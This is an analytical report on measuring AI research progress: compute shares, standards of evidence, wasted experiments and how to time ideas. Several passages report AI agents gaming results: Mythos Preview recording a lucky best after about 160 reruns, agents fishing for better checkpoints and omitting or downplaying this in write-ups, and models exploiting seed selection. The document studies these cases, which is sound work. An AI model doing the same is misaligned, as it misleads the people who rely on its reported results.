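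Operation counts also depend on numerical precision. The same chip can do about one and a half times as many operations per second if it stores numbers less precisely, so a lab that switches to lower precision may report more operations from the same hardware.

GPU-hours and operations also differ when chips sit idle. A chip that a researcher has reserved but isn't using adds GPU-hours but no operations, so counting GPU-hours gives a lab credit for wasted chip time. According to Denain and Wu, research has more of this idle time than final training runs, because of failed jobs, debugging and waits between runs.

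Counting operations avoids that but gives little weight to reinforcement-learning experiments, which may occupy as many chips for as long. GPU-hours are the better unit when chips are scarce, since a reserved chip is unavailable to everyone else. A forum reply, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, finds that utilisation in large training runs varied by less than a factor of two over six years. Converting between the two units is therefore fairly safe for large runs but riskier for a mix of small experiments.

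Agents complicate the total further because they run on chips too. OpenAI's median researcher used $600 of agent computing each day in August. At $2 per GPU-hour, a typical rental price in Epoch AI's estimates, that would pay for 300 GPU-hours, enough for one of Hugging Face's standard trials. The agents probably used fewer GPU-hours than that, because list prices include a profit margin.

If a lab counted the computing power used to run AI agents as part of its experiments, its weighted count would rise whenever the agents wrote longer answers. If it didn't report that computing power at all, readers couldn't tell if it had moved chips from experiments to agents. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model computing power for experiments and for agents as separate inputs to research, and ask companies to publish the share of spending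 that goes to each.

Chan and colleagues also list experimentation and the internal use of agents separately in their proposed breakdown of computing power. They expect the main difficulty to be sorting jobs into categories, and suggest software that labels each job as it reaches the cluster. Jobs that fit both categories would need a rule, such as an experiment that tests a new agent by having it write code.

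### How OpenAI's computing power divided in 2024

No leading company publishes a full breakdown, but Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024. Around $500 million of this went to final training runs, the runs that directly produced the models OpenAI released.

Experiments used at most the remaining 90% or so, because that share also covers synthetic training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

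The $5 billion comes from press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024. The documents included projections for the rest of the year and listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research computing, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years, so it doubled the $1 billion. Without the doubling, the total would be $4 billion and the final runs' share would be about 12%.

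Epoch AI also had to estimate the cost of the final runs. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days. At the low end of both ranges, the run would have used 86 million GPU-hours, as much as 288,000 of Hugging Face's standard trials. A final run of that size can take chips away from experiments for months, so a count at *w* = 1 that excludes final runs could fall sharply while a lab trains its next model.

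In March 2026, Denain and Wu compared the OpenAI figure, by then 9.6%, with estimates for two Chinese companies that had disclosed their spending when they listed on the stock market. Final runs took 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose cost is very uncertain. Without the Hailuo models, the figure falls to about 12%.

These figures are all shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations, because they keep chips busier. If OpenAI's final runs achieved twice the utilisation of its other research work, 9.6% of the spending would have bought about 17.5% of the operations.

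The OpenAI estimate describes 2024, and the company has grown a lot since then. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power for all purposes in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. An up-to-date breakdown would also need a line for coding agents, which the 2024 estimate doesn't have. The median OpenAI researcher was still making only modest use of them at the start of 2026.

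## What counts as a validated result in machine learning

A count of experiments, weighted or not, does not show how many reached a correct conclusion. Cycle time and yield both depend on judging whether a result is valid. Cycle time ends when a result is validated, and yield is the number of results that meet the lab's standard of evidence divided by the number of experiments.

Machine learning has no agreed standard for what counts as a validated result. A lab could choose any of the six below, listed from weakest to strongest. The compute estimates are for runs the size of Hugging Face's standard trial, about 300 GPU-hours each.

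| Standard | Approximate cost | Errors that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| The run finished | 300 GPU-hours | The idea may do nothing, or do harm |
| It beat a baseline once | 300 GPU-hours, or 600 if the baseline needs a new run | Lucky seeds and weak baselines |
| It beat a well-tuned baseline over several seeds | 3,000 GPU-hours for five seeds of each version, plus tuning | Bugs, and gains that depend on one codebase or model size |
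| Someone else reproduced it | About the same again, plus another researcher's time | Flaws that both attempts share |
| It held at larger scale | 60,000 GPU-hours for one pair of models with ten times the parameters and ten times the text | Failures at still larger sizes |
| It entered the production training recipe | Engineering work and a place in the main training run | Useless changes that arrived alongside useful ones |

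### Finished runs and single wins

A finished run shows that the code worked. If a lab counts every finished run as a result, its yield is just the share of experiments that didn't crash.

Beating a baseline once is weak evidence that a change helps. Both scores depend partly on the random seed, so a change that does nothing has an even chance of scoring higher than the baseline. A change that improves the average score by one standard deviation across seeds would score higher about 76% of the time.

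Repeated attempts make a lucky win more likely. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes how the model, after working to speed up a piece of code, ran about 160 more experiments, most of them on identical code, to get a good measurement. It recorded 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although it had noted a stable median of about 7.58. The new best was about two standard deviations better than usual. In 160 tries, luck alone would produce at least one measurement that good about 97% of the time.

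The same thing happens when researchers test many ideas and keep the one with the best score, since the winner was probably lucky as well as good. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) measured the effect in systems that rewrote their own instructions and kept any version that scored better on a small test. They also scored every version on 600 separate questions not used in the choice. When the small test had 16 questions, the final version's score on it was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than its accuracy on the separate questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

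### Several seeds

The number of seeds a test needs depends on how small a gain the lab wants to detect. Suppose scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of σ, and the change improves the average score by δ. A test that detects 80% of such gains and passes 5% of useless changes needs about

*n* = 12.4 × (σ/δ)²

runs of each version. If the gain is as large as the seed variation, that is 12 or 13 runs of each. A gain half as large takes about 50.

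Researchers have often dealt with random variation by removing it, for instance by fixing the seed. A fixed seed lets others reproduce a result, but it doesn't show whether another seed would give a similar one. *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research* (2023) criticised removing the variation and proposed treating it as measurement noise and including it in significance tests. Even with several seeds, five runs can be too few. *RevengeBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, used five and cites earlier work suggesting that scores on small reasoning tests stabilise only after about 30.

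The nanoGPT speedrun is a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants must bring the model's validation loss, its prediction error on text kept out of training, down to 3.28. For a result to count, the rules in the competition's code repository, *modded nanogpt*, require enough runs to show at *p* < 0.01 that the average loss meets this target. A recipe whose true average loss misses the target therefore has less than a 1% chance of passing.

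The competition also has a track in which contestants change only the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the model's parameters, and try to use as few training steps as possible. *A Physical Response-and-Memory Model for Muon Optimization* (2026) gives the rule for this track:

(3.28 − average loss) × √*n* ≥ 0.004

The loss varies by about 0.0013 between seeds, so the average of *n* runs with different seeds varies by about 0.0013/√*n*. The required margin below the target is always about three times that, which a recipe exactly at the target would achieve by luck about once in a thousand attempts. A single run would have to reach 3.276, the average of four runs 3.278, and the average of sixteen 3.279.

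The calculation assumes that contestants decide how many seeds to use before they see any results. Someone who keeps adding seeds until the average is low enough gets many chances to pass. Prime Intellect had seen models exploit this in earlier trials, so when it set AI agents to work on the speedrun for *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (2026), it required exactly eight runs on seeds that the agents could not change.

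The competition's tuned baseline needed 3,290 training steps to pass under Prime Intellect's rule, compared with 3,250 in the official listing. A lab that measured its old recipe by the stricter rule and its new one by the looser rule could report saving 40 steps without having improved anything.

With enough runs, even a trivial gain can pass a significance test. OpenAI's Parameter Golf, a similar contest, therefore requires record submissions to improve on the current leader by at least 0.005 nats (the unit of loss), as well as to reach *p* < 0.01.

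### A well-tuned baseline

Running more seeds does not correct for a weak baseline, because every run repeats the same unfair comparison. Optimiser research shows how large the resulting error can be. Papers claimed that many alternatives to AdamW, the usual choice, train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast, but few developers switched.

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. The Stanford team compared eleven optimisers, including AdamW, on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. They tuned each optimiser separately, changing one setting at a time and keeping any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, until no further change did. They did this for several model sizes and amounts of training text.

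Speedup here means the number of tokens AdamW needs to reach a given loss, divided by the number the new optimiser needs. If the new optimiser reaches that loss after 10 billion tokens and AdamW would need 13 billion, the speedup is 1.3.

Several of the earlier papers compared their optimiser with AdamW using settings from the 2020 GPT-3 recipe. Wen and colleagues changed one of those settings, the learning rate, and made AdamW up to twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model. Much of the claimed advantage could therefore have come from a badly chosen learning rate in the baseline. No optimiser was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW.

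The ranking of optimisers could also depend on when in training they were compared, because some reduced the loss quickly at first and then levelled off. A researcher who stops the runs early to save computing power may choose the worse optimiser.

The formula for the number of seeds covers only the final comparison. Before that, researchers have to find good settings for both versions, which can take many more runs. Fair tuning is easy to skip because researchers naturally spend more effort on their own idea than on the method it is meant to replace.

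### Reproduction by someone else

A second researcher who repeats an experiment, preferably with separate code, can catch bugs and lucky choices that the first missed. This can take little compute in competitions for very small models. *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that its organisers reran every record. Their five runs of the original baseline took about six hours of training. By the ninth record, training took less than a minute, and 31 runs took about half an hour. Thirty-one runs the size of Hugging Face's standard trial would take about 9,300 GPU-hours.

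A speedrun record may not be easy to repeat. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, May 2026) describes a new record that the blogger and two classmates submitted. They first ran the previous record's code ten times on their own machine. Its average loss was 3.27941, just below the target, but the spread between runs implies a *p*-value of about 0.1, too high for the competition's rule. The earlier record wasn't necessarily lucky, since their machine used different chips from the official one, but the result shows how narrowly a record can pass.

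Hardware matters more when the claimed gain is in speed. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) reran code changes accepted as speedups in three benchmarks. Some changes from each benchmark slowed the program in at least one test on another machine.

Reproducing a record also doesn't show which change produced it. The students had slightly adjusted the model's attention mechanism and cut training from 1,440 steps to 1,410. Their new recipe passed, with an average loss of 3.27865 over ten runs. To test whether the adjustment mattered, they also trained the old model for 1,410 steps, and it failed with an average loss of 3.28316.

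*Speedrunning Relational Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026) presents a series of records over which training became about eight times as fast, but describes them as "not controlled comparisons". It uses a separate comparison over several seeds to show what each change contributed, and another test to see whether the gains carry over to new data.

### Larger scale

A careful, reproducible result may still hold only for small models or for one training setup. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang and colleagues tested more than 40 published changes to the transformer in a shared codebase, using a model with about 220 million parameters. Most of the reported gains disappeared or were no larger than the variation between random seeds.

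An update, *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026), tested 20 newer changes on models with 1.2 billion parameters. Only two passed a significance test corrected for the number of comparisons. When the researchers tried one of the two at 3 billion parameters, training broke down at a similar point on all three seeds, which suggests a real problem with the method at that size.

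Wen and colleagues also found that optimiser gains shrank with scale. Muon, one of the strongest alternatives to AdamW, was about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW at the smallest model size but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. At the larger size, the Muon model's average score on a set of language benchmarks was no better than AdamW's (66.98 against 67.15).

In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) dispute that the decline is inevitable. They found that Muon stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters if researchers adjusted its settings correctly as the model grew. With a less suitable adjustment, the speedup at the largest size fell below 1.1 times.

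One difference between the studies is weight decay, a setting that stops parameters from growing too large. Wen and colleagues found that a single value worked well enough for Muon in their small models, so they didn't retune it for larger ones. Qiu and colleagues found that weight decay should fall as the model gets wider. If Qiu and colleagues are right, Wen and colleagues underestimated Muon at 1.2 billion parameters, and a good idea can fail a scale test because of poor settings.

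Small errors in the loss have large effects on these estimates. Qiu and colleagues calculate that loss falls so slowly as computing power increases that a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in computing power. Slightly poor training settings could therefore hide a 1.4-fold speedup entirely. Tuning thoroughly at large scale would prevent this, but few labs can afford to repeat large runs many times.

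### Entering the production recipe

METR (2026) traces Muon from the third record in the nanoGPT speedrun to production use in two large Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Kimi K2's developers trusted a variant of Muon enough to use it in a very expensive training run, but they would have had to train the same model again with AdamW to learn how much it saved them.

Production recipes combine many changes, so a useless one can survive because the model as a whole improved. A lab may also reject a real improvement because it would complicate the code or because the main run has begun. If cycle time ends at adoption, it depends heavily on the lab's release schedule, since an idea that just misses one model has to wait for the next, however quickly researchers tested it.

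### When a negative finding counts

A negative finding will never enter a production recipe, but it can keep a lab from putting more work into a bad idea. It should count as a validated result if the test was sensitive enough to detect a gain worth having. A slightly worse score on one seed does not meet that standard, because a change with a real gain equal to the standard deviation across seeds would still score worse about 24% of the time.

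With more runs, researchers can say how large a gain they have ruled out. Suppose a speedrun contestant runs each version eight times, the loss has a standard deviation of 0.0014 across seeds, and the two averages come out equal. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in loss is then −0.0014 to +0.0014. In djdumpling's experiments, cutting 30 steps raised the old recipe's loss by about 0.0038, so the test rules out a saving of more than about 11 steps, but not a saving of five.

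The researcher also has to show that the idea was tested fairly. Several of the students' experiments had bugs in their first versions. To catch such errors, the students required each redesigned model to produce output identical to the old model's before training began. Prime Intellect found that weaker AI agents treated their own crashes as evidence against an idea, and that one of them, Grok 4.5, twice dropped a technique because of bugs in its own code.

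Even a sound negative finding applies only to the conditions of the test. Several optimisers that failed for the students need more than 1,500 steps to become effective, which is longer than the whole speedrun, and the students thought they might still help in longer training. A useful record of a negative finding would therefore state the model size, the length of training and the smallest gain the test could have detected.

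### Two hundred candidate changes

Suppose a lab tests 200 changes, 10 of which help. Its test detects 80% of real improvements and passes 5% of useless changes. On average, 8 real improvements and 9.5 of the 190 useless changes will pass, so fewer than half of the 17.5 apparent improvements are real.

The 5% error rate is the share of useless changes that pass the test, not the share of wins that are false. The share of wins that are real also depends on how many of the candidates helped. If agents proposed 1,000 changes and still only 10 of them helped, the same test would find, on average, 8 real gains and 49.5 false ones, so only about 14% of the wins would be real.

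A second independent test of the 17.5 wins would pass 80% of the real improvements and 5% of the false ones, leaving about 6.4 real and 0.5 false. About 93% of the remaining wins would then be real. At 13 runs per candidate, the first test takes 2,600 runs, and the second adds only about 230, or 9%, because the first has already eliminated most candidates.

Negative findings are correct more often than positive ones in this example, largely because good ideas are rare. Of the 182.5 changes that fail the first test, only two would have helped, so almost 99% of the rejections are correct. But a lab that rejected all 200 without testing any would still be right 95% of the time.

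The next table adds the weaker standard of beating a baseline once, assuming that each real gain is as large as the variation between seeds.

| Standard | Real wins | False wins | Share of wins that are real | Yield per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the baseline once | 7.6 | 95 | 7% | 51% |
| Passed one test over several seeds | 8 | 9.5 | 46% | 9% |
| Passed two independent tests | 6.4 | 0.5 | 93% | 3% |

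The weakest standard produces about 15 times as many "validated results" as the strongest, but only slightly more real improvements. Weaker standards also shorten cycle time. If each test over several seeds takes a week, a lab that drops the second test halves the time it spends testing a successful idea and reports 2.5 times as many validated results. It adopts 1.6 more real improvements and nine more useless changes. Anyone who saw only the yield and the cycle time would think that research had become much faster.

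This calculation assumes that the two tests' errors are independent. If both tests use the same badly tuned baseline, many of the false wins will pass the second test too. A second researcher using new seeds, separate code and a freshly tuned baseline would remove more of them than rerunning the same script.

### Anthropic's early claims

The system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports that, in the first weeks of internal use, several claims circulated that the model had independently made a major research contribution. Anthropic followed up on each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than first thought, or different in kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. In other cases, the full timeline made it harder to say who deserved the credit.

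A count made in those first weeks would have included several major AI contributions that the company later revised. The seeds and baselines might all have been sound, since a well-tested gain can still be credited to the wrong author. A lab that wants to measure its agents' contribution therefore needs to check who had each idea as well as whether it worked.

The system card doesn't give the number of claims or the size of the corrections. Anthropic acknowledges that focusing on positive claims introduced some selection bias. Contributions that staff had overlooked or underrated would not have come up for review, so the exercise was much more likely to reduce the model's apparent role than to increase it. Anthropic also cites the episode as one of its reasons for concluding that AI had not doubled the company's pace of progress, so outsiders have some reason to want to see the underlying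 cases.

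## Failed, duplicated and uninformative experiments

The share of experiments that succeed is a poor guide to how many were wasted, because a disappointing result can save months of work and a lab learns nothing new from a correct result it already had.

An experiment can be wasted because it crashes, gives a void result, duplicates another experiment or is uninformative. The table shows how each could happen when a lab tests whether a new optimiser should replace its current one. The last row describes a sound experiment with a negative answer, which isn't waste.

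| Outcome | What happened | What the cluster's log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | A chip failed on the first day and nobody resumed the run | A failed run |
| Void result | A typing error left the old optimiser switched on in both models | A completed run |
| Duplicate | Another team had settled the same question a month earlier | A completed run |
| Uninformative experiment | The lab had already committed to the old optimiser, whatever the test found | A completed run |
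| Sound negative | The new optimiser was no faster, so the lab kept the old one | A completed run |

Only the crash stands out in the log. A count of completed experiments gives the other four equal credit.

Void results are the most dangerous, because a lab may act on them. If both models used the old optimiser, their scores would be almost identical, and a researcher could easily conclude that the new optimiser makes no difference. Agents can cause such errors in new ways. In one of Prime Intellect's speedrun trials, an agent noticed that its code had changed unexpectedly and suspected that a helper agent had edited the shared files. It later told its helpers only to analyse, and not to edit files or launch runs. If it hadn't noticed the change, its next runs could have tested something it didn't intend.

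Repeating a test is not always duplication. Extra seeds add evidence until the question is settled, and an old result can stop holding when the rest of the recipe changes. The stronger agents in Prime Intellect's trials benefited from retesting earlier choices, which a ban on all repeats would have prevented. Claude Opus 5 set a new record by retuning an optimiser setting after other parts of its recipe had changed. Kimi K3 removed two changes that had helped it reach its previous record, because a later change had made them useless.

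### What an experiment is worth

An experiment's value is the improvement it can be expected to bring to the next decision:

value = expected outcome if the lab decides after seeing the result − expected outcome if it decides now

Suppose a lab is choosing between its current training method and a new one for a main training run of 300,000 GPU-hours. Adopting the new method will save 30,000 GPU-hours if it works and waste 20,000 if it doesn't. The researchers think it has a 30% chance of working.

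If they decide now, adopting the new method has an expected gain of 0.3 × 30,000 − 0.7 × 20,000 = −5,000 GPU-hours. They should keep the current method, which has an expected gain of zero.

Now suppose the lab can run a test that gives the right answer 90% of the time, whether or not the method works. There is a 27% chance that the method works and passes (0.3 × 0.9), and a 7% chance that it doesn't work but passes anyway (0.7 × 0.1). If the lab adopts the method only when it passes, the expected gain is 0.27 × 30,000 − 0.07 × 20,000 = 6,700 GPU-hours, before subtracting the compute the test uses. Running each method five times at the size of Hugging Face's standard trial would take about 3,000 GPU-hours, so the lab should run the test.

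If the method fails the test, as it probably will, the lab will do what it would have done anyway. The test is still worth running because a pass would change the lab's decision.

The same calculation gives very different answers when the researchers start out more certain.

| Chance that the new method works | Value of a test that is right 90% of the time | Value of a perfect test |
|---|---|---|
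| 1% | 0 | 300 |
| 10% | 900 | 3,000 |
| 30% | 6,700 | 9,000 |
| 40% | 9,600 | 12,000 |
| 70% | 3,300 | 6,000 |
| 90% | 0 | 2,000 |
| 99% | 0 | 200 |

A test is most valuable when the method has a 40% chance of working, because adopting and rejecting it then have the same expected outcome. At 99%, even a perfect test is worth only 200 GPU-hours, less than a single standard trial uses. A test that is right 90% of the time is worth nothing at 99%, because a negative result would more likely be wrong than right. The researchers should adopt the method whatever the result, so the experiment is uninformative even if it runs without problems.

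Higher stakes can justify a perfect test of something almost certain. If the main run were 100 times as large, and its gains and losses grew in proportion, the perfect test would be worth 20,000 GPU-hours even when the lab was already 99% sure. The less accurate test would still be worth nothing, because the lab would have no reason to act on a failure.

Unlike a count of bits, this measure accounts for how much a decision matters. It also provides a quick check before launching a run. The researcher writes down what the lab will do after each possible result, and if the action is the same every time, the run has no value for that decision.

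An experiment that doesn't inform a current decision might still be useful for a later one. A strict rule against such experiments would also exclude exploratory work, which often aims to find new questions.

### How good practice distorts the count

Researchers often stop a poor run early to save computing power. Successive halving does this systematically. It gives every candidate a short run, drops the worse half, trains the rest for twice as long and repeats until one is left.

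For example, suppose a full run takes 320 GPU-hours and a lab runs 32 candidates for 10 GPU-hours each. Sixteen of them continue to a total of 20 GPU-hours each, eight to 40, four to 80, two to 160 and one to 320. If the survivors resume from their checkpoints, the search takes 1,120 GPU-hours, as much as three and a half full runs. The next table compares two such searches with a lab that runs every candidate to the end.

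| | Every run completed | Two searches by successive halving |
|---|---|---|
| Runs started | 7 | 64 |
| Runs that reached full length | 7 | 2 |
| GPU-hours | 2,240 | 2,240 |

A lab that switched to successive halving would report a ninefold increase in experiments if it counted every run started, but a 71% fall if it counted only full-length runs. If each search answers one question, each counts as one experiment, however many candidates it includes.

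Stopping early can also discard a good candidate that starts slowly. Hyperband reduces this risk by running successive halving several times, with some searches giving many candidates very short runs and others giving fewer candidates longer runs before dropping any. Agents may also need limits on when they can stop a run. In earlier trials, Prime Intellect saw models end runs much too soon.

Better debugging can lower the number of experiments a lab logs. Suppose a lab answers 100 questions a week, but 20 of its first attempts have bugs and must be repeated, so it logs 120 experiments. After it improves its checks, only five first attempts have bugs, and it answers the same 100 questions with 105 experiments. Throughput has fallen by 12.5%, though the lab has learned just as much and now has spare chips. If it used those chips for new questions, it would log 120 experiments again but answer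 about 114 questions.

A small simulation can sometimes make a training run unnecessary. In Prime Intellect's trials, DeepSeek V4 Pro first tested several possible optimiser rules in a simulation on a CPU. The simulation showed that the property the model was aiming for was mathematically impossible, so the model changed its target. A count of only GPU runs would have left out this work.

Throughput can therefore fall because research has improved. Fewer repeated experiments might help explain the nearly flat line that Grendel1209 saw in OpenAI's November charts, though the line would look the same if agents had added pointless experiments while people ran fewer useful ones.

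### Whether agents raise or lower waste

The most optimistic evidence is opinion about AI systems that did not yet exist. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) is based on interviews in March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, had replaced each employee. The researchers discussed how such a workforce could remove subtle bugs, monitor experiments constantly and stop hopeless ones sooner. They also estimated how much faster the experimental part of a project would go with no bugs, or with better-designed experiments.

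| Researcher | With no bugs | With better-designed experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% faster | 15% faster |
| 2 | 1.5 to 2 times as fast | A smaller gain than from removing bugs |
| 3 | 2 to 5 times as fast | 2 to 4 times as fast |
| 4 | 2 to 5 times as fast | 2 to 5 times as fast |
| 5 | 5% faster | 10% to 15% faster |

The researchers gave very different estimates of how much faster experiments would go without bugs. A fivefold speedup would mean that bugs now take up 80% of the time, and a 5% speedup would mean they take up about 5%.

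Some of the disagreement may come from the word "bug". Defined broadly, a bug includes running an experiment and then realising the question was misguided, which is closer to an uninformative experiment than to a coding error. One interviewee thought avoiding these subtle bugs would bring a significant gain. Another doubted that anyone could choose experiments much better than good researchers already do, because the results are so noisy. The interviewees also noted that researchers lose little time to bugs in large experiments, since they usually find them at smaller scale first.

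OpenAI's September report contains some evidence that agents help with broken experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 at several teams' office hours for troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in a main support channel also declined, and OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel that had absorbed them. This suggests that researchers now need less human help to repair failures, but it doesn't show that fewer experiments fail.

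Agents also seem well suited to watching for runs that should stop. In its November report, OpenAI put their success rate at 79% for monitoring training runs, compared with 25% for writing code that serves models. However, noticing that a run has gone wrong is easier than judging whether it was worth starting, and the evidence on agents' scientific judgment is much less favourable.

Researchers whom OpenAI interviewed for the November report criticised agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI. They credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said Codex had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. These complaints don't measure how often agents' experiments are wasted, because interviewees may remember the worst cases or may now be giving agents harder work.

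The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes a similar weakness in other sciences. Across several case studies, agents finished well-defined tasks quickly but couldn't reliably judge whether their work was scientifically correct. In AI research, agents like these would cause fewer experiments to crash but more to produce invalid results.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of employees. An October summary of the project, Hong, Burnham and Bye's *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), gives graphic design and planning research projects as examples of this work. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. An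 agent with these habits would probably repeat known experiments and miss errors in new ones. But this is indirect evidence about how agents choose ideas, because the tasks come from a research group that studies AI rather than a lab that trains frontier models.

In a more direct test, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave 3,000 GPU-hours each to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and asked the agents to find a new training method. The goal was to match the gains from a method in a recent paper that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of those gains, and Sol seems to have copied it from earlier work. Fable's method brought no improvement.

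When Fable and Sol struggled to make progress, both agents repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave useless methods more chances to score well by luck. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol didn't mention its reruns in its write-up. A lab that counted runs would have recorded these as activity, and if it trusted the write-ups, it might also have recorded a validated result.

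The method was probably in the training data of a newer model, Fable 5.1, which tried to implement it but gave up after several negative experiments. Since the method had worked for the paper's researchers, the fault was probably in Fable 5.1's implementation or settings, and its negative results were unsound.

Impatience was already causing agents to fail in *InnovatorBench*, a set of 20 research tasks that tested models such as GPT-5 and Claude 4. According to Paper Notes, the agents could handle much of the coding but often failed at longer projects. Other causes included poor management of resources and reasoning that followed a template.

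Some newer agents are much more careful. Prime Intellect gave its agents a slightly high estimate of the random variation between runs, and in 62 of about 100 trials they measured it themselves. In 42 trials, they also discovered that runs with the same seed can give slightly different results, because GPUs don't repeat calculations exactly. This variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so the agents could detect smaller differences with the same compute by comparing two recipes on a shared seed. The strongest agents tested borderline results on three seeds and ran eight only when their noise estimate justified it.

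Agents therefore seem to reduce the time that researchers lose to crashes, but they can add void results and duplicates when nobody checks their work. How much they add depends heavily on the model. When Prime Intellect compared its agents' best runs after equal numbers of experiments, Fable 5 and Opus 5 still led. Results vary a lot between trials, but the gap was large. Over its full run, Fable 5 closed 82% of the distance between the baseline and the human record, while GPT-5.5 closed 8%. A lab that switched to a stronger agent could learn far more from the same number of experiments.

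## Timing an idea from proposal to validated result

An idea's cycle time is the gap between two dates:

cycle time = date the result was validated − date someone first stated the idea

To time an idea, a lab needs rules for setting the start and end dates. The end date depends on the standard of evidence the lab has chosen. The start date is harder to set because ideas rarely begin at a definite moment.

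### When the clock starts

One workable rule is to start timing from the earliest dated record of a proposed change and its expected effect. "Removing duplicate pages from the training text will lower the loss" qualifies because it is specific enough to test, whereas "We should clean up the data" is too vague.

Suppose someone writes down an idea in week 0, and the team discusses it for a year before an engineer starts coding it in week 52. The first run starts in week 54. The idea beats the baseline once in week 55, meets the lab's full standard in week 58 and enters a production model in week 70.

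| Clock starts at | Weeks to first win | Weeks to validated result | Weeks to adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| First written statement | 55 | 58 | 70 |
| First code | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| First run | 1 | 4 | 16 |

The cycle time is 58 weeks, but a lab that defined the start and end differently could report anything from one week to 70. The choice also changes how much agents appear to help. If agents had cut coding from two weeks to one, the time to a validated result would have fallen by 2% measured from the first statement of the idea, by 17% measured from the first code, and not at all measured from the first run.

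If an idea sat in a document because nobody had time to code it, agents could remove that delay, but a clock that starts at the first line of code would not capture the improvement. Counting the time before coding is sometimes unfair, though, for instance if the idea needed a larger cluster than the lab had. Reporting the time before and after coding starts as separate figures would let readers see both. Researchers could still shorten the official cycle by not writing ideas down until they were ready to test them.

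Some ideas change midway. A researcher might propose removing duplicate pages, find after five weeks that this doesn't help, and then try showing the model those pages less often, which works three weeks later. The lab could defensibly count this as one idea that took eight weeks, or as a negative finding after five weeks followed by a positive one after three. It shouldn't restart the clock in week five and omit the first attempt, because it would then report a three-week success and no failure. A new idea can have a new clock if the old idea stays on the record, as a validated negative or as abandoned.

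For an idea from a published paper, the lab should start timing when someone there proposes trying it. The time since publication instead measures how fast ideas spread between organisations. Kimi K2's developers, for example, adapted the Muon optimiser, so they didn't have to invent it and could draw on other people's evidence that it worked. A lab that begins taking more of its ideas from papers may report shorter cycles simply because someone else did the early work.

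Agents also complicate timing because they can produce ideas with very little effort. If an agent lists 200 possible changes in an afternoon, timing each one from its proposal would fill the records with ideas that nobody intends to test. The lab could instead start timing an agent's idea when a person or agent selects it for testing, but it would have to apply the same rule to people's ideas before comparing agents with people.

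### Ideas that haven't finished

Averaging cycle time over the ideas that finished this month makes research look faster than it is. The average leaves out abandoned ideas and counts recently started ones only if they finished quickly.

The bias can produce an apparent speed-up just when a lab adopts agents, even if no idea moves faster. Suppose half of a lab's ideas take two weeks and the other half take ten, so the true average is six. The lab starts four ideas a week, then doubles that to eight. Two weeks later, twice as many quick ideas begin to finish, while the slow ideas now finishing still date from before the change. For the next eight weeks, the lab finishes four quick ideas and two slow ones each week, and the average for finished ideas falls to 4.7 weeks before returning to six.

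The remedy is to follow every idea from its start date and estimate what share has finished after a given time. Statisticians call this survival analysis because medical researchers use it to estimate how long patients live when many are still alive at the end of a study.

Suppose a lab validates results only at reviews held when an idea is four, eight and twelve weeks old. It has followed 40 ideas, of which 20 began twelve weeks ago, ten eight weeks ago and ten four weeks ago. Eighteen have finished, in an average of 7.1 weeks.

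| Age at review | Ideas that reached this review unfinished | Finished at this review | Share of those finishing | Estimated share of all ideas finished by this age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 40 | 8 | 20% | 20% |
| 8 weeks | 24 | 6 | 25% | 40% |
| 12 weeks | 12 | 4 | 33% | 60% |

After the first review, 32 ideas were unfinished, but eight of them began only four weeks ago and haven't reached the second review. Dropping them from the calculation leaves 24. The last column comes from multiplying the shares that remain unfinished at each review. By week 8 the product is 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60, so 40% have finished. By week 12 it is 0.60 × 0.67 = 0.40, so 60% have finished.

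Fewer than half of the ideas finish within eight weeks, and the median idea takes twelve, although the finished ideas averaged only 7.1 weeks.

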